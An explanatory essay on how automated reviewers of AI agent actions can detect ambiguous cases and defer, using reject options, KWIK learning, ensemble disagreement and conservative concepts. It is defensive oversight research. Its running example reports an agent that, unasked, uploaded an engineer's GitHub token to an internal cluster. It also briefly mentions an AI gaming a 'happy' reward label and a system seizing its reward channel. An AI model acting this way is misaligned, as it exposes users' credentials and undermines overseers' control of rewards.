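# Conservative defaults and deferral when it is unclear whether a new case is safe

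## When labelled examples leave a new case open

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and sending data over a network. Some of these actions do harm, so a developer may add a classifier, an automated reviewer that sorts each proposed action as safe or unsafe before it takes effect. The classifier learns from labelled examples, which are past behaviours that someone has marked safe or unsafe.

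No collection of examples covers everything an agent might do, so a reviewer will eventually see an action that shares only some features with the unsafe examples. Two rules may fit all the examples equally well, yet one classifies the action as safe and the other as unsafe. The action is then an open case, and the developer needs a policy for it. Engineers have worked on similar problems since the 1950s, when the unclear inputs were badly printed numerals on cheques.

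### A token on an internal cluster

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a few entries from an internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's authentication token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects, to an internal compute cluster. The token works much like a password, so anyone who has it can act as the engineer on GitHub. Anthropic attributes the incident to an overeager model taking initiative in a way the user had not intended. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report on an earlier model, records some increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings".

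We can reduce the incident to a small model with three yes/no features. S means that the material is secret, D that it leaves the organisation, and U that nobody asked for the action. Suppose the reviewer has learned from only two labelled examples.

| Behaviour | S | D | U | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent posts an engineer's token to an outside website, unasked | yes | yes | yes | unsafe |
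| Agent copies a public test file to the internal cluster, as the engineer requested | no | no | no | safe |
| Agent uploads an engineer's token to the internal cluster, unasked | yes | no | yes | none yet |

The two labelled examples differ in all three features, so they don't show which feature makes the difference. A candidate rule is a rule for telling safe from unsafe that fits all the labelled examples so far, and there are dozens of them here. One is "Unsafe if the material leaves the organisation", which allows the new upload. Another is "Unsafe if secret material moves without a request", which blocks it.

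Common sense does not quite settle the case. Anyone who can read the files on a shared cluster can read a token stored there. But a job on the cluster may need a credential to fetch private code, and Anthropic's reviewer makes an exception for "standard credential flows". Anthropic logged the real upload as misbehaviour, so its answer is now known, but a reviewer with only the two labelled examples could not derive it.

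### Three responses and two errors

The reviewer can allow the upload, block it, or refer the case. Referral, also called deferral or escalation, means holding the upload and passing the decision to a person or a more careful reviewer.

Allowing an unsafe behaviour is a missed harm, or false negative, and here it would leave the token where others could copy it. Stopping a safe behaviour is a wrongful block, or false positive, and here it would leave the engineer with a failed job. When a chat assistant turns down harmless requests, this is usually called over-refusal. Anthropic measures missed harms as a share of dangerous actions and wrongful blocks as a share of benign ones. The two percentages are easy to misread side by side because benign actions are much more common. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a reviewer that misses 20% of the dangerous ones and blocks 1% of the rest produces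 2 missed harms and about 100 wrongful blocks.

A referral avoids both errors for the moment, but it delays the decision and takes some of the reviewer's attention, and the reviewer may still make either error. How often to refer therefore depends on how bad each error would be and how much the delay and the reviewer's attention matter.

Abstention is narrower than referral. A classifier abstains when it gives no verdict on a case, but the system still has to do something with that case. The default is what the system does when nothing settles the case. A system that abstains and then lets the action run has a permissive default, even if its designers never chose one.

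### Why a classifier gives a verdict anyway

An ordinary two-class classifier cannot leave a case open, because it returns one of two labels for every possible input, including inputs on which the training examples have no bearing. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can abstain, describes this as a drawback of learned models in general. Training selects one of the many rules that fit the examples, and the finished classifier contains no record of the others.

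One might hope that the classifier's confidence would reveal the problem. A small calculation shows why it need not. Logistic regression is a standard method that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The two labelled examples give it no reason to prefer one feature to another, so it assigns S, D and U the same weight *w* and puts the dividing line halfway between no features and three. Counting each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, its formula is

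$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w(S + D + U - 1.5)}}$$

The new upload has two of the three features. The classifier gives an 88% probability that it is unsafe with *w* = 4, and 98% with *w* = 8. The size of *w* depends on how long training runs and how heavily the developer penalises large weights, neither of which affects how dangerous it is to move secrets within a company. The high percentage rests on a rule that nobody chose, that two features out of three are enough to call an upload unsafe.

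Larger models have the same weakness. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, retells a well-known story about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did remarkably well, but researchers then noticed that every Soviet tank had been photographed on a sunny day and every American one on a cloudy day, so it had only learned to detect brightness. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the story a fable and gives different details about the photographs, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. Taylor and colleagues also report a similar case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about from his own laboratory. A classifier there sorted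 microscope slides of bugs by the size of the bubbles in them, which differed because the slides for each kind of bug had been made on a different day.

Testing on held-out examples does not reveal the problem if those examples have the same gaps as the training data. A classifier that responds to brightness passes every test in which all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found this pattern in working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. The same training procedure could produce many models that scored equally well on tests but behaved very differently in deployment. Such failures can also go unnoticed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned of "silent and unpredictable bad decisions"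 on inputs unlike the training data.

### Four sources of doubt

Letting the classifier abstain solves only part of the problem, because the right next step depends on why the case is unclear.

In the running example, the labelled examples fit several rules, so the case should be referred to a person who can supply the missing label. Once someone marks the internal upload unsafe, the rule "unsafe only if the material leaves the organisation" is ruled out for this case and every later one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, describe the general task as finding the dimensions on which the training set carries no information and asking the operators about them.

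Not every such dimension is worth a question. Soares and Fallenstein contrast whether human-shaped things are actually human, which matters a great deal, with whether there is a breeze, which doesn't. The two token examples also leave open whether the hour of the upload matters, but there is no need to ask an engineer about that.

The system also has to ask the right question. Arbital describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has learned to classify by brightness and asks its user about patches of random pixels at intermediate light levels. The baffled user answers "not tanks" each time, and the classifier ends up with a very precise threshold for the wrong concept. A reviewer that asked only which kinds of credential count as secret would make the same mistake, because it would assume that S matters and never ask about D.

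A different kind of doubt arises when a case resembles nothing the reviewer has seen. Suppose the agent switches off the cluster's logging. No secret moves and nothing leaves the organisation, so all the candidate rules about secrets and destinations classify the action as safe. This is weak evidence of safety, because none of the labelled examples, safe or unsafe, involved logging. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes of such cases: the training set cannot contain every situation, an adversary may construct an input to mislead the classifier, a sensor may break, or conditions may change over time. The sensible response is to hold the action and refer it to someone with time to examine it.

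A permanent block would go too far, because unfamiliarity is weak evidence of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail catastrophically, points out that a difference from the training data does not by itself establish failure, and that inputs can look familiar even though their relation to the correct label has changed. For example, if the organisation opens its cluster to outside contractors, an upload that used to be harmless may no longer be, even though it looks the same.

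Sometimes the rule is clear but a fact is missing. Whether U holds depends on whether the engineer consented, which the session record may not show. This difficulty is common in practice. In most of the missed harms Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user said amounted to permission. Collecting more labelled examples does not help here because, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, identical-looking cases will still carry different labels if the deciding feature is absent from the input.

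The agent should still refer the case, but to the engineer, with the narrow question of whether they wanted their token on the cluster. The upload should wait for the answer. Under Anthropic's instructions, the reviewer likewise treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised "until the user says otherwise". If the engineer says yes, U is removed and the case has S alone, which matches neither labelled example, so the rule for it is still open.

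Finally, people who know all the facts may still disagree about the standard itself. One security officer may regard the internal cluster as part of the company's protected space, while another holds that tokens should never leave an engineer's own machine. If such cases go to whichever reviewer is on duty, the labels will depend on the rota, and a classifier trained on them will learn the inconsistency. Whoever has the authority to set the policy should settle the question. Until then, reviewers should apply one declared default to all such cases. Where a secret could be exposed, blocking is the safer default because exposure can't be undone.

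Anthropic's reviewer shows how much a policy of this sort can affect the result. Its users can define which systems are inside the trusted boundary, but by default the boundary includes only the code repository where the agent is working, so the internal cluster is outside. If D follows the same boundary, the upload has all three features and matches the labelled unsafe example exactly. Soares and Fallenstein treat the deeper question of what one ought to do when uncertain about what one ought to do as still largely philosophical.

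### From cheque readers to AI alignment

The option of withholding a verdict comes from pattern recognition. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated reading printed characters as a statistical decision in which the machine could either name a character or reject it. Chow assigned each outcome a loss, highest for a misreading and lowest for a correct reading, and derived the rule that minimises the expected loss. Some misreadings could be given a higher loss than others, since mistaking a four for an asterisk may do less damage than mistaking it for a nine. In Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), rejected characters go to a rescan or to manual inspection, and they include some that the machine would have read correctly. Interest in the method has since revived, and *Classification with Reject Option*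 (2025) connects the revival with the use of machine learning where mistakes have serious consequences.

Chow took the statistics of the print and the noise as given, so the only uncertainty was which character a particular smudge had been. The alignment agendas of 2014 to 2016 addressed uncertainty about the classification rule itself. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk, Jessica Taylor described a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs and then meets a wild cat. The picture may be perfectly sharp, but the training examples do not determine whether "cat" includes wild cats, and Taylor wanted the classifier to flag the image as ambiguous. Soares and Fallenstein had named this problem ambiguity identification, and Taylor and colleagues regarded it as the same technical challenge that Amodei and colleagues were approaching as robustness to changed conditions.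 Chow minimised the average loss, whereas Taylor and colleagues looked for guarantees that after a certain period a system makes no significant mistakes at all, because in some settings a single one could be catastrophic.

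## Detecting disagreement among the rules that fit the examples

When two rules fit the same examples but classify a new case differently, the system needs a way to detect the disagreement. MIRI's researchers called this task inductive ambiguity identification, induction being the step from examples to a general rule. In the fable of the tank classifier, the photographs fit one rule about the type of tank and another about the brightness of the picture. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that such a collection contains no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask the user about them. Soares and Fallenstein, in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, suggested that the system could ask about a new example that resembles the training data but differs along the neglected dimension, which here is brightness. If the example were a bright photograph of an American tank and the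 user labelled it American, the brightness rule would no longer fit.

### Counting the rules for the token upload

The token example is small enough to count every candidate rule. Three yes/no features give eight combinations, and a rule assigns "safe" or "unsafe" to each. The two labelled examples fix two of the eight verdicts and leave six free, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the examples. Half of these rules classify the new upload as unsafe. Without some assumption about which rules are reasonable, the examples give no information about whether the upload is safe.

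One plausible assumption is that each feature can only make an action worse. This excludes oddities such as "unsafe unless the material is secret". Leaving aside the two constant rules, which give every action the same label, 18 rules satisfy the assumption, and all 18 fit the examples. Thirteen classify the upload as unsafe and five as safe. The five are:

- Unsafe if the material leaves the organisation.
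- Unsafe if secret material leaves the organisation.
- Unsafe if material leaves the organisation without a request.
- Unsafe if secret material leaves the organisation without a request.
- Unsafe if material leaves the organisation and is either secret or unrequested.

All five rules require D, which the upload lacks. The other 13 include "unsafe if the material is secret", "unsafe if nobody asked" and the two-out-of-three rule that logistic regression produced.

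Now suppose an engineer asks the agent to copy a token to the internal cluster, and a reviewer marks this safe. The case has only S, so the label eliminates the five rules under which secrecy alone makes an action unsafe. All five had classified the unrequested upload as unsafe, so the count becomes 8 against 5, and the upload is still an open case.

It is tempting to read 13 out of 18 as a 72% probability of danger. But the count depends on which rules were on the list to begin with:

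| Rules allowed | Classify the upload as unsafe | Classify it as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule that fits | 32 | 32 |
| Each feature can only make an action worse | 13 | 5 |
| Unsafe when the action has every feature on some list | 3 | 4 |
| One feature decides | 2 | 1 |

The majority answer changes in the third row, although the upload is the same. Counting also gives a rule that is obvious to a security officer the same weight as one that nobody would think of. To get a probability, someone has to say how plausible each rule was before the examples came in. Bayesian classifiers work this way, but Taylor and colleagues point out that they become uncertain in the right places only if they contain the right variables, such as one for how much the light level matters. Choosing those variables is hard in practice. The counts do show that the examples leave the case undecided, since both columns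 are above zero in every row.

### Answering only when the rules agree

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, built a theory of learning around this kind of disagreement and called it KWIK, after the title. For a finite list of rules and error-free labels, the method has four steps:

1. Start with every rule on the list.
2. When a case arrives, work out the verdict of each remaining rule.
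3. If the verdicts agree, give that verdict.
4. If they differ, output "don't know", obtain the correct label, and delete every rule that gave the other verdict.

If *H* is the set of remaining rules, *x* the case and *y* its label, the last step replaces *H* with

$$H' = \{h \in H : h(x) = y\}$$

At least one rule disagreed with the label, so *H′* is always smaller than *H*. A list of *N* rules can therefore produce at most *N* − 1 don't-knows. If the true rule is on the list, the method never gives a wrong verdict, because the true rule is never deleted and the method answers only when all the remaining rules agree.

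The bound for the 18 rules is 17 don't-knows, but the actual maximum is six, because only six combinations of features lack a label and the method never asks about the same one twice. In the worst case, the reviewer asks about S, D and U separately and the answer is "safe" each time, which cuts the 18 rules to 13, then 10, then 8. It then has to ask about each pair of features, which cuts the 8 rules to 4, then 2, then 1.

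Some answers settle several cases at once. If a person marked the token upload safe, only the five rules in the list above would remain. All five classify S alone and U alone as safe, so the reviewer would never ask about either. But if the "safe" label were a mistake, it would also apply to those two combinations.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either man is. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who only memorised past evenings might have to see every group. But there are 90 ways to pick an instigator and a peacemaker, so an owner who rules out pairs that don't fit past evenings will be unsure on at most 89 evenings.

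The guarantee holds whatever order the cases come in, even if an adversary picks them. Much of learning theory assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. This assumption is risky for a safety reviewer, because an agent's actions may change once the reviewer starts to block some of them. Spammers already adapt to spam filters in this way, and Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn that a classifier is in use.

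### Where the guarantee stops

This method is reliable only if the true rule is on the list. If the user had asked the agent to switch off the cluster's logging, S, D and U would all be absent, as they were when the agent copied the public test file, so all 18 rules would classify the action as safe. If it were actually unsafe, the reviewer would allow it without signalling any doubt. The reviewer also wouldn't learn from the mistake, because under KWIK it receives a label only after answering "don't know".

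Li and colleagues left open how to adapt the framework when the true rule is not on the list. A later variant, agnostic KWIK, handles some such cases, but Taylor and colleagues report that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for simple linear rules.

The labels also have to be right, because one wrong label can delete the true rule for good. KWIK methods for noisy labels exist, but they need many more of them. To estimate a single unknown frequency to within *ε*, with a probability of at most *δ* of missing by more, Li and colleagues use

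$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

observations. Suppose a developer wants to know how often reviewers would call one particular kind of action unsafe, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence. The formula gives 185 independent labels for that one kind of action.

Even with perfect labels, there can be too many referrals. Consider rules of the form "unsafe when the action has every feature on some list", with *n* features to choose from. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "safe" whenever it is unsure, and will make at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner, which refers a case when it is unsure, may need a number of referrals that grows like 2^(*n*/2). With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may make about a million referrals. Every one of those mistakes would be a missed harm, so the guessing learner is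 acceptable only if the organisation can survive that many.

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple sets of rules, such as short lists and low-dimensional linear rules. A neural network can represent far too many rules for anyone to list. KWIK is therefore more useful as a standard for what a cautious reviewer should do than as a method for direct use on a large model.

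### Choosing what to ask

A KWIK learner takes cases as they come. In active learning, the learner chooses which cases a person should label, and a good choice rules out many candidate rules whatever the answer turns out to be. Suppose the reviewer has learned that the unrequested token upload was unsafe, which leaves 13 rules. A question about S alone will eliminate at least five of them. A question about D alone guarantees only four, and one about S and D together only three. So a good next question is whether the upload would have been safe if the engineer had asked for it. (A question about U alone is equally good.)

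This calculation is possible because all the rules are already known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the Arbital entry on ambiguous inductions, argues that the harder task is to notice that a second concept exists. Most methods for choosing questions assume that the learner has roughly the right concept and only needs to find its exact boundary, which is why the hypothetical tank classifier kept producing questions about light levels. Yudkowsky wants the system to determine whether there is more than one plausible idea that the user could have been trying to communicate.

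The entry tentatively suggests some ways to look for the other concept. A developer could block the concept the system has already learned, retrain the system, and see whether it finds a substantially different concept that also fits. The developer could also generate random instances of the learned concept and test whether a second program can tell them apart from the real positive examples. For example, if the system has learned to identify bright images, and random bright images look nothing like the photographs of Soviet tanks, the photographs have something in common that the concept leaves out. A third approach is to draw a narrower boundary around the examples, which leads to the idea of conservative concepts.

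A commenter on the entry objected that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about each proposed classification. The hard part would then be motivating the system to ask, since it could already spot the ambiguity. The reply was that a system that uses induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't assume it has already solved this problem. The commenter agreed, but added that earlier, easier inferences could still guide later ones if the designers thought hard about how far to trust the lowest levels. The objection is stronger now, because current language models can describe several readings of an instruction in plain words. But these models also learn from examples to predict what a person would say, so their predictions can be wrong in the same way.

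### Training one network to hold several rules

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to search for a second concept in a neural network without listing the rules. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One rule that fits these pictures classifies by the animal, and another classifies by the background. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

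Their method, DivDis, trains a network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. It needs the usual labelled examples and also a collection of unlabelled examples from the setting where the classifier will work. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

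where *f*ᵢ is the *i*-th head and the two *λ*s set the weights of the terms. The first term makes every head fit the labelled examples. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The third stops a head from giving the same label to nearly everything.

Low mutual information requires the two heads' answers on the unlabelled examples to be close to statistically independent, which pushes the heads towards different features. Rewarding opposite answers would be simpler, but one head could then reverse the other's answers on those examples while both sets of answers were still based on the background.

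After training, the method finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most. A person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels.

The researchers tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, in which every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble, which combined two separately trained models, reached 34.8% on its own worst combination. Letting a person choose the better of those two models raised the figure only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. In an artificial task that paired handwritten digits with pictures of cars and trucks, DivDis scored over 75%, while standard methods did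 no better than guessing.

On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, DivDis detected tumours in samples from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method. But on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an earlier method when the researchers could use group labels to tune the settings.

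Safety reviewers that are trained separately could fail in the same way as the ordinary ensemble. If they share training data and a preference for simple features, they can all learn the same shortcut. Their agreement would then show only that the shortcut was easy to learn, but a developer could mistake it for a sign that the case is clear.

### The unlabelled examples decide which rules come apart

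DivDis can separate two rules only if its unlabelled examples include cases on which they differ. In the token example, it can't separate S from D if all the secret material in the log left the organisation and everything else stayed inside. The log has to contain a secret that stayed inside or something non-secret that left, though that case doesn't need a label.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that rewards its models for contradicting each other. DivDis worked best when the shortcut gave the right answer on half of the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT when it was wrong on all of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data departed from these conditions. A developer can't easily check which condition holds, because that requires the correct labels.

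The choice of network also mattered. Moving from the best to the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered the score by up to 20 points, and the ranking of combinations changed from one dataset to another. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two rules.

They also proved that diversity alone is not enough. For any set of *m* unlabelled cases with two possible labels, there can be 2*m* − 1 rules that all fit the training data, and any two of them agree on at most half of the cases, yet none is right on more than half, which is no better than guessing. The method works because the network tends to find sensible features. The same tendency leads an ordinary classifier to the shortcut when the shortcut is the simplest feature.

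The researcher Stuart Armstrong came to a similar view of unlabelled data through work on what he calls concept extrapolation. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI that receives reward for images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. Once it can change the text, it produces unsmiling faces labelled "happy". The smile and the word had always appeared together, but now they don't, which Armstrong calls model splintering. He wants the system to notice this and generate several possible meanings of the reward.

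A very large number of candidate rules can fit the examples. In Armstrong's example, each labelled image shows either a handwritten zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is a feature that could separate the classes. The useful split is between top and bottom if the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, but it is somewhere else if they include digits with mismatched halves. Armstrong believes the sensible candidates will be fairly easy to find in realistic cases, but says he has not proved this.

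Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, with a method that looks for concepts that fit the training data and differ on only some of the new inputs. This is closer to a reviewer's situation, since most of an agent's actions are routine and all sensible rules should agree on them. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of unlabelled examples from outside the training distribution. This helps when a developer has no log from the new setting, but such a method still can't identify which features that are correlated in training will stop being correlated there.

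### Comparing the verdicts of several language models

Recent work on language models mostly uses a simpler method, which is to give the same case to several models, or to one model several times, and check whether the verdicts differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared 12 models this way. It found that some models had wrongly refused many of the biology requests with high disagreement. Other disagreements came from unclear guidance, as in a vaping scenario where some models refused and others wrote material encouraging people to quit.

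Guard models are language models that screen prompts and responses. Different companies trained them on different data and towards different policies, so they are not a set of candidate rules in the KWIK sense, and two of them can disagree about a case that either company would regard as settled. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found inconsistent safety policies across both the public test sets and the guard models. Qwen3Guard itself has a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe, and the operator has to choose whether to treat those cases as unsafe by default (strict mode) or safe by default (loose mode).

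A split can also result from a plain error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined cases on which language models acting as annotators disagreed. In some, the prompt was unsafe but the response was safe, and the models split even though the task was to label only the response. In others, the policy had a gap, such as how to treat a response that refuses a request but explains how to search for the answer. Still others reflected different values, for example about sexual content. Better instructions might fix the first problem, but the other two need a decision from whoever sets the policy.

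A developer can give all the models the same written policy to reduce disagreement that comes only from applying different ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this for an image classifier in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026). Their system invents borderline cases, such as a shopping-mall display that offers live puppies in separate transparent compartments like a vending machine, and generates pictures of them. The classifier and three model raters then judge each picture independently.

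Of 392 proposed cases, the classifier and all three raters agreed on 347. On another seven, the raters agreed with one another but not with the classifier, which suggests the classifier was wrong. The raters disagreed with one another on the remaining 38, but after reading one another's arguments, they agreed unanimously on 27 of them. Only the last 11 cases, 2.8% of the total, needed a jury of three stronger models, which disagreed on two.

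This method finds cases for review with little effort, but the three raters were separate calls to the same model. Like the ordinary ensemble in the Waterbirds test, they may all overlook the same things, so the 347 unanimous cases are not necessarily clear. Discussion among the raters may also produce agreement on cases that are still open. Liu and colleagues did not check the agreed labels against human judgments, and models can lead one another to the same wrong answer. A developer deciding which cases to refer to a person should therefore keep a record of the first vote.

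The link between model disagreement and human disagreement is still uncertain. Two trained experts disagreed on 24 of 100 images that the system had found through model disagreement, and on 17 of 100 images chosen without using model disagreement. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 18 percentage points, so there may be no real difference.

There is better evidence that borderline cases are useful as examples once they have labels. Liu and colleagues tested a classifier on 918 images that an earlier model had misjudged, of which 872 were unsafe. With the written policy alone, the classifier missed 41.3% of the unsafe images. When it was also given the four most similar images from a pool of 350 ordinary ones, it missed 29.7%. With a pool of 50 images that the system had selected for disagreement, it missed 24.5%, although the uncertainty ranges for 29.7% and 24.5% overlap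 slightly. With a pool of the same kind built by older models, it missed 40.5%, almost as many as with the policy alone. The test included only 46 safe images, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many safe images would be wrongly blocked because of the extra examples.

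## Treating as safe only what the examples show to be safe

The default for an unlisted action depends on whether the developer lists harmful actions or safe ones. A denylist blocks the known harms and allows everything else, while an allowlist allows only the actions known to be safe. In the token example, each list has one entry. The denylist contains posting a secret to an outside website without being asked, and the allowlist contains copying a public file to the internal cluster when asked. The other six combinations of S, D and U are on neither list, so the denylist allows all six, including the token upload, and the allowlist blocks them.

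Security engineers have long preferred the allowlist. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965, a system should refuse access unless some rule grants it. The argument for it is that designers of a large system will overlook something, and omissions from an allowlist are easier to notice. A legitimate user left off an allowlist will complain about being turned away, but an intruder left off a denylist gets in, and nothing in normal use reveals it. In the running example, the engineer would soon notice a failed job, but a token could sit on the cluster for months before anyone found it. The fact that wrongful blocks are easier to notice doesn't determine how many of them an organisation should tolerate.

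Many guard models work more like denylists, because they learn from examples in a fixed set of harm categories. *RSafe* (2025) describes a harmful text that the guard model ShieldGemma-9B failed to flag. The text fell outside the categories ShieldGemma was trained on, which were dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. RSafe itself is a guard model that reasons about whatever categories the operator specifies, so an operator can add one when the need arises, but someone still has to think of it first.

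### Conservative concepts

An allowlist of exact past actions would be useless to an agent, since almost every new command differs from earlier ones in some detail. The boundary has to be wider than the examples, and Yudkowsky discusses how much wider in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. A conservative concept is a rule that is simple and also accepts as few cases as possible. Suppose someone has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit:

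| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Accepts 9? | Accepts 23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | no limit | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule picks the first. It then accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with 3 and 19 except that they are odd. The last rule is as narrow as possible but can never accept anything new. The two in the middle are conservative concepts. We can write the trade-off as a choice of the rule *h* that fits the examples and minimises

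$$C(h) + \beta V(h)$$

where *C* is the rule's complexity, *V* is the share of possible cases it accepts, and *β* sets how much narrowness matters. With *β* = 0 the learner picks the odd numbers, and with a very large *β* it picks the bare list. There is no obvious way to choose *β*. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a natural category at all.

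Yudkowsky's main example is a system that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. None of the ten contained botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule that separates the burritos from the other things doesn't mention poison. A developer could add a burrito with botulinum as a negative example, but the system might still accept one with ricin, and if that were ruled out too, one with radioactive iodine. A conservative concept instead uses a narrow rule based on the positive examples. Since the five good burritos contain no poison of any kind, this rule may exclude poisons that the developer never thought of. It must still allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in its exact molecules.

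A good burrito and a poisoned one can look the same in a photograph, so Yudkowsky also wants the concept to cover the objects that cause the images, not the images themselves. A reviewer of commands has the same problem. If the allowlist contains the text of a command that runs a backup script, anyone who edits the script can change what the command does without changing its text.

Learning theory has a stricter version. The conservative classifier in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) is the smallest rule in a given class that fits the examples, and it is meant for cases where no false positive is acceptable. For a safety reviewer, a false positive is a harmful action accepted as safe. A smallest rule does not always exist. If exactly one of S, D and U decides whether an action is safe, the three possible rules accept different actions, and none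 of them is narrower than the other two.

Taylor and colleagues suggested a definition that avoids this difficulty by counting only unambiguously positive cases as positive. Here, that means the reviewer allows an action only if every candidate rule classifies it as safe. With the 18 rules under which each feature can only make an action worse, the reviewer allows only actions with none of the three features. It would stop the token upload, but it would also stop an engineer's request to copy a token within the organisation.

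### Whether an ordinary learner already does this

Every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and developers can already make one kind of error count for more than the other. In the discussion under the Arbital entry, one commenter suggested that a conservative concept is roughly what an ordinary classifier learns when it minimises

$$100(1-\lambda)\,\text{FP} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{FN} + \lambda R$$

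where FP and FN are the false-positive and false-negative rates, *R* penalises complexity, and *λ* sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity.

A heavier penalty does not help with the numbers, because it applies only to errors on labelled examples. "All odd numbers" makes no errors on the seven labelled numbers, so raising the factor from 100 to a million would change nothing, and the complexity term would still favour the simplest rule. More generally, as a reply in the discussion points out, the examples may be ambiguous in ways the developers don't know about. A heavier penalty helps when the examples include near misses. But Taylor and colleagues note that people may find such odd cases hard to label, and that many models trained on a large number of them can still be fooled by other odd cases.

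Paul Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, proposed instead that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like one. Yudkowsky was not convinced that this would be conservative. If the positive examples were fresh burritos and some of the negative ones were stale, the system might move so far away from staleness that a person would no longer recognise the result as fresh. It would avoid this if one of its hypotheses were that a burrito can be too fresh, but something would have to supply that hypothesis. Yudkowsky did allow that fitting many hypotheses well at once might be a form of conservatism.

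Three days later, Christiano (2016) separated two situations. In one, the developers simply hope that the system will extend the examples in the intended way, and Christiano felt hopeless about that. In the other, a judge can recognise a burrito given enough time, and the system only has to avoid mistakes. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the system will learn it without anyone building conservatism in, because the judge gives a high reward for sticking to definite burritos.

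Yudkowsky asked whether such a judge could exist, since a system might seize control of the reward channel or use a poison unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano thought the judge would probably need to be only modestly more powerful than the system. If it checked 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as many resources on each check as the system uses to make a burrito, and checking would still take only half the resources of production. But he thought the biggest open problem for this approach was finding a strategy by which the judge reliably wins.

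Christiano's argument is strongest for an agent's reviewer when people can judge a sample of actions correctly and the organisation can tolerate the mistakes the reviewer makes while learning. With two labelled examples and no judge, the reviewer would have no reward from which to learn what "definitely safe" means, so the developer has to deliberately choose a narrow rule.

### Searching inside a narrow boundary

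A small flaw in the boundary is more serious when an agent is capable, because it can choose among many actions. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that has been shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must make a new screwdriver. If the learned concept includes tiny screwdrivers and these are cheaper to make, the system will make them. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that an optimiser often pushes the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

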